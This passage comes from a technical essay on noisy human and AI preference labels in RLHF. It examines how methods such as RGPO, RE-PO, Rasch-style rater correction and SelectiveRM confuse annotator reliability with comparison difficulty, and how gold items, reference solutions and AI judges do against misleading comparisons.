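RGPO also classifies many more comparisons as ties than ordinary voting does (29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2, compared with 12% of each) and drops all of these ties. Part of its gain may therefore come from leaving out divisive comparisons. Huang and colleagues checked a simpler version of this explanation by dropping the comparisons on which MultiPref's annotators had reported the least confidence. That raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as RGPO's, but hardly changed the length-corrected rate.

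### Do the reliability scores account for difficulty?

RGPO has no difficulty parameter, only the annotators' matrices and the overall frequencies of A, B and ties. Huang and colleagues nevertheless state that their reliability scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, and so do not unfairly penalise an annotator who labelled many ambiguous ones.

Suppose two annotators are equally able, and other people's votes have already settled the correct labels. One annotator gets comparisons that someone of this ability labels correctly 95% of the time, and the other gets harder ones, where that rate is 60%. RGPO fills in each annotator's matrix with the share of their labels that match the inferred truth, so the first annotator's entries will be about 0.95 and the second's about 0.60. GLAD could give both annotators an ability of 1 and attribute the difference to how easy the comparisons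 are, with ease values of 2.94 and 0.41.

Huang and colleagues justify their statement by pointing out that the labels and the matrices are estimated jointly. Joint estimation reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of three annotators who were each right 73% of the time, a two-to-one vote gave the majority's answer a probability of 0.73. The dissenter then gets a credit of 0.27 instead of zero, but the average credit for the three is only 0.58. On a unanimous vote, all three get 0.95. An annotator who receives many divisive comparisons will therefore still get a lower score.

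The statement is true in the narrow sense that the score gives equal weight to true As, true Bs and true ties, so it does not fall merely because an annotator received more ties than others did. But within each class, a comparison with gibberish counts as much as the average-speed comparison.

On HelpSteer2, the reliability scores may partly measure difficulty. The dataset does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a comparison as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The first three artificial annotators behaved alike, but the later ones differed from them. Only comparisons with more than three labels have these later annotators. If those comparisons were more contentious, the differences in "reliability" would partly reflect which comparisons received extra labels.

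### Re-estimating labels during training

RE-PO, the method that Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, developed, uses the language model itself to judge the labels. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that their label is correct on any comparison. At each training step, the language model's current preferences give a probability p that the labelled answer really is better. The confidence in the label is then

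w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The training loss treats the label as correct with probability w and wrong with probability 1 − w. After each batch of comparisons, the method moves its estimate of each annotator's reliability slightly towards the average confidence in that annotator's labels. It needs only one label per comparison because it uses the model's own prediction in place of other annotators' votes.

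RE-PO has no difficulty parameter either. The nearest thing to one is p, which is close to 0.5 when the model rates the two answers about equally. As in Bradley–Terry, only these near ties count as hard. If the model strongly prefers the correct solution but annotators can't see the error in the other one, RE-PO attributes their mistakes to low reliability.

The table follows a label for solution A from a careful annotator (reliability 0.9) as the model comes to prefer solution B. The "push" is the size of the training signal towards A, omitting a constant factor. It is 1 − p under ordinary DPO and w − p under RE-PO.

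| Model's probability that A is better (p) | Confidence in the label (w) | Push under RE-PO | Push under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

Cao and colleagues write that when confidence is very low, the loss reverses the direction of training. By their formulas, this does not happen in the DPO version as long as the annotator's reliability is above 0.5, because w is then always larger than p. The label still moves training in the right direction, but by the last row its effect has shrunk by over 90%.

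On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral model from 28.5% to 35.5% and of a Llama model from 40.8% to 44.1%. The data used for these results had no annotator IDs, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. On MultiPref, where they could estimate a reliability for each of 227 people, the two models gained 3.0 and 4.4 points.

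The seven-point gain for Mistral depended on a starting reliability of 0.9. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the gain was between 2.4 and 2.9 points. Label smoothing, a simpler method that treats every label as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO on the length-corrected measure in two of the eight pairings of model and training method.

Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability if the language model's preferences already match the true ones. They tested this by adding controlled amounts of noise to copies of a dataset, and the estimates followed the true values closely. They also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. A model already biased toward headings and a confident tone is misaligned in this sense on the average-speed comparison, even if it does well on most others.

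### Harsh raters and labels that contradict their neighbours

Educational testing has a long tradition of correcting for harsh and lenient examiners. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to the summarisation data that Stiennon and colleagues released. Fifteen raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers, from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The model is an extension of the Rasch model:

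log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

Three of the raters tended to be severe and three lenient, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. On raw scores, an older model called T5 ranked first among the models, but after a correction for these habits, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept, and without a known correct ranking it can't show that the new order is more accurate.

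This model gives each criterion, such as accuracy, a difficulty that is the same for every summary. The paper also tests a version with a separate term for each source of summaries, but the data could not determine its parameters.

Severity matters much less in a comparison. If one annotator judges both solutions, their severity lowers both scores equally and cancels out. Correcting for severity is useful when different people score different answers, or when developers rank whole models by average scores. But an annotator who notices more errors also gives lower scores and looks severe, so the model would add back points that the annotator had good reason to take off.

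*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* assumes that the chance of a wrong label differs from item to item. Its method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model on individual answers with ratings. It uses optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching a labelled answer to a prediction rises with the difference in meaning between the two texts and with the gap between the label and the predicted score. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen fraction of the data and leaves the items with the highest costs out of training. In practice, this drops labels that contradict those on similar answers.

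The method does not estimate how hard an item is, and its mathematical guarantee about the error on clean labels covers only the items it keeps. If most well-presented wrong solutions in a dataset have high ratings, a single correct low rating for solution B conflicts with its neighbours' ratings, and the method could easily remove it.

An automatic check reported in the same paper flagged 4% of the labels in HelpSteer, a human-rated dataset, and 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, both human preference datasets. Nobody confirmed these suspected errors by hand. A rate near 50% may be due more to the check itself, or to differences in taste, than to careless annotators.

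### Hard item or poor annotator?

Suppose one annotator labels only maths comparisons, another labels only chat, and nobody else labels either set. Even if the developer later learns that the first was right 60% of the time and the second 90%, the developer cannot tell whether the first annotator is less able or the maths is harder. GLAD fits the 60% equally well with an ability of 1 and an ease of 0.41, or with an ability of 0.2 and an ease of 2.03.

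With one label per comparison and no known answers, the developer can't even learn the 60% and the 90%. The remedy is overlap, where several people label the same comparison and each person labels many kinds of comparison. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per answer, and stress that repeated ratings are not enough if separate groups of raters never score the same material.

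Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe the same ambiguity in labels from ordinary users, who sometimes see two answers to their own question and click on the better one. Their model gives each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1:

P(user prefers the first model's answer) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where μ is the share of cases in which an attentive user would prefer the first model. Suppose a user prefers it 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive, with the first model better in 60% of cases. Or the first model may always be better, and the user has an attentiveness of only 0.2. Both produce identical labels, however many the developer collects. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ separately.

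*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses the same kind of formula to rank generative models, with a Bradley–Terry probability for each pair in place of μ. Each rater guesses with a fixed probability and otherwise judges by the gap in quality. This works for ranking because the same few models appear in many comparisons, whereas most answers in a preference dataset appear in only one.

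Overlap between annotators lets GLAD separate ability from ease, but ease itself combines the reward gap with how visible that gap is. Khorasani and colleagues examined this ambiguity. In their starting model, the probability of choosing the better answer is σ(Δ/q), where Δ is the reward gap and q is a noise scale specific to the prompt. A gap of 3 with a scale of 15 gives the same 55% probability as a gap of 0.2 with a scale of 1. Multiplying the scale and every gap for a prompt by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

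Extra information in the same units as the reward can make it possible to determine q and the reward gaps Δ separately. Khorasani and colleagues assume that each comparison also has a known margin m, in those units, based on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. The score for a comparison becomes (Δ − m)/q. They prove that these scores determine q and all the gaps if and only if there is no way to assign one fixed number to each answer so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers for the two answers compared.

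Suppose three answers to one prompt have margins of 1 for the first over the second, 1 for the second over the third, and 2 for the first over the third. Assigning the answers the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduces all three margins, so the scale, q, stays unknown. If the last margin is 1 instead, no three numbers reproduce the margins. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third then cancels the unknown reward gaps and leaves −1/q, so if the result is −0.5, the scale is 2.

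Hardly any real data meet the condition. Of the 22,756 prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' HelpSteer3 training data, 22,112 had only one pair of answers, and just 12 satisfied the theorem. In eleven of those, the same pair appeared twice with different strengths of preference, and the twelfth had a loop of linked comparisons. Another label on the same pair adds nothing if it repeats the choice and strength of preference. None of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 qualified. Even for the 12 qualifying prompts, the theorem can't be applied directly, because it assumes the scores are known and real labels record only choices and strengths.

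Khorasani and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict a scale from features of the prompt, sharing information across the whole dataset. Of these methods, this one comes closest to having a difficulty parameter, although the scale describes the prompt and not the pair of answers. Judged by a reward model on 800 test prompts, a Llama model trained with the learned scale beat the DPO model 65.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the same method with a constant scale. But they caution that the scale may not measure annotators' uncertainty. They prove that in one version of their method, variation in answer length is enough to produce different scales.

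### What the filters remove

Methods that trust agreement treat hidden differences and misleading comparisons in opposite ways. Suppose that five independent annotators label each comparison, and a developer keeps only those with a five-to-none or four-to-one vote:

| Comparison | Accuracy of each annotator | Majority wrong before filtering | Share kept | Majority wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
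| Easy | 95% | 0.1% | 98% | under 0.01% |
| Hidden difference | 55% | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| Misleading | 20% | 94% | 74% | 99% |

The filter discards most of the comparisons with hidden differences but keeps about three quarters of the misleading comparisons, nearly all with the wrong label. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of each, misleading comparisons make up about two thirds of what remains.

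RGPO's weights have a milder version of this effect, since a three-to-two vote keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one, but RGPO removes ties entirely. In the summary for general readers, Huang and colleagues say the aim is to let the model focus on examples where people strongly agree. Giving less weight to near ties and contested comparisons makes sense, because their labels carry little information about correctness. But in the average-speed comparison, five votes for solution B would produce the maximum weight.

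RE-PO produces a similar distortion through the model's predictions. Suppose solution A is better but only 20% of annotators choose it, and the model is trained on these labels alone. Ordinary DPO would converge to a 20% probability that A is better. RE-PO, with annotator reliability fixed at 0.9, would converge to the p that satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.2, which is 12.5%. If only 10% choose A, the probability goes to zero, because the assumed 10% error rate accounts for all the correct labels.

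The published gains don't rule this out, because both methods were scored mainly by automatic judges of chat answers, which may share the annotators' taste for good presentation. Some researchers also remove difficult comparisons from their tests. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* evaluates models only on pairs where participants had called one answer "much better", because their weaker preferences often changed on a second viewing. This is reasonable for measuring personal taste, but a test of correctness with the same rule would leave out many pairs whose differences are hard to see.

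Developers could instead give less weight to labels where annotators probably lack the necessary knowledge, whether or not the annotators agree. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback should match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual correctness than models trained with existing methods. This approach could reduce the weight of a unanimous vote for solution B, but the developer would need evidence beyond the votes that annotators are unreliable in that case.

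### Which remedy for which difficulty

| Remedy | Near tie | Hidden difference | Misleading comparison | Contested comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labels | little to gain | helps, but slowly | makes the wrong majority larger | measures how opinion divides |
| Abler annotators | little to gain | helps if they find the error | helps if they see past the presentation | does not settle taste |
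| Gold items at several levels of difficulty | little to gain | measures how often people miss errors | reveals accuracy below 50% | has no correct label to use |
| Reference solutions | little to gain | makes the error easier to find | gives a reason to doubt the better-looking answer | does not exist |

A developer who doesn't know which kind of difficulty is common in a dataset should probably start with gold items, because they are the only remedy in the table that measures the problem directly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* uses them in the usual, less informative way, to monitor how committed annotators are, with one commitment level per person. Easy gold items can catch people who click at random, but they can't show whether an attentive person would notice the false step in solution B.

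Suppose an annotator is right on 95% of easy gold items and 25% of misleading ones. On a test with nine easy items for each misleading one, the annotator would score 88% overall, which looks acceptable. Reporting the two groups separately would show the low accuracy on misleading items. With 25 misleading items, the margin of error for that group would be about 17 points, small enough to show that even a single annotator does worse than chance on them.

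Misleading gold items are hard to make well. A developer could insert a mistake into a correct solution, but Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, caution that inserted errors may not resemble those that models make naturally. The developer also has to decide which unlabelled comparisons resemble the misleading gold items, because the test alone shows that a problem exists but not which labels to distrust.

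Reference solutions help with one comparison at a time, and *Hard2Verify* shows how much work thorough checking takes. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent mathematics competition problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer, and collected 200 solutions from three leading models of 2025. With the official solutions available, annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. Each annotation went through three rounds of review. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or on a claim without enough support.

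Annotating *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that a preference label takes at most five minutes. At the *Hard2Verify* rate, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons of two solutions each would need 50,000 hours, about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Developers can spend this much time per comparison on gold items and a few high-stakes comparisons, but hardly on a whole training set.

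The models usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. An annotator who checks the opening and skims the rest would approve many of the 68 flawed solutions.

### AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper, and developers already use them to label preferences. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit and colleagues) tested 29 models as checkers, and the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the incorrect ones. Five judges like that could easily agree on solution B, and an annotator model would then assign that label a higher probability of being right. GPT-5 did far better, averaging 86.5% accuracy across correct and incorrect steps. Models have improved a lot since then, so the best current judges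 would probably find more of these errors.

A language model judge needs more than skill at finding errors, because language models tend to prefer their own output. This bias is a particular problem in RLHF, where the answers usually come from a language model. If the judge is the same model or a closely related one, it may find solution B convincing for the same reasons that led the model to write it. Adding more copies of the judge would then repeat the mistake. A developer can measure this bias with the gold items used for human annotators, if some of those items pair a correct human answer with a polished wrong one from the judge's own model.
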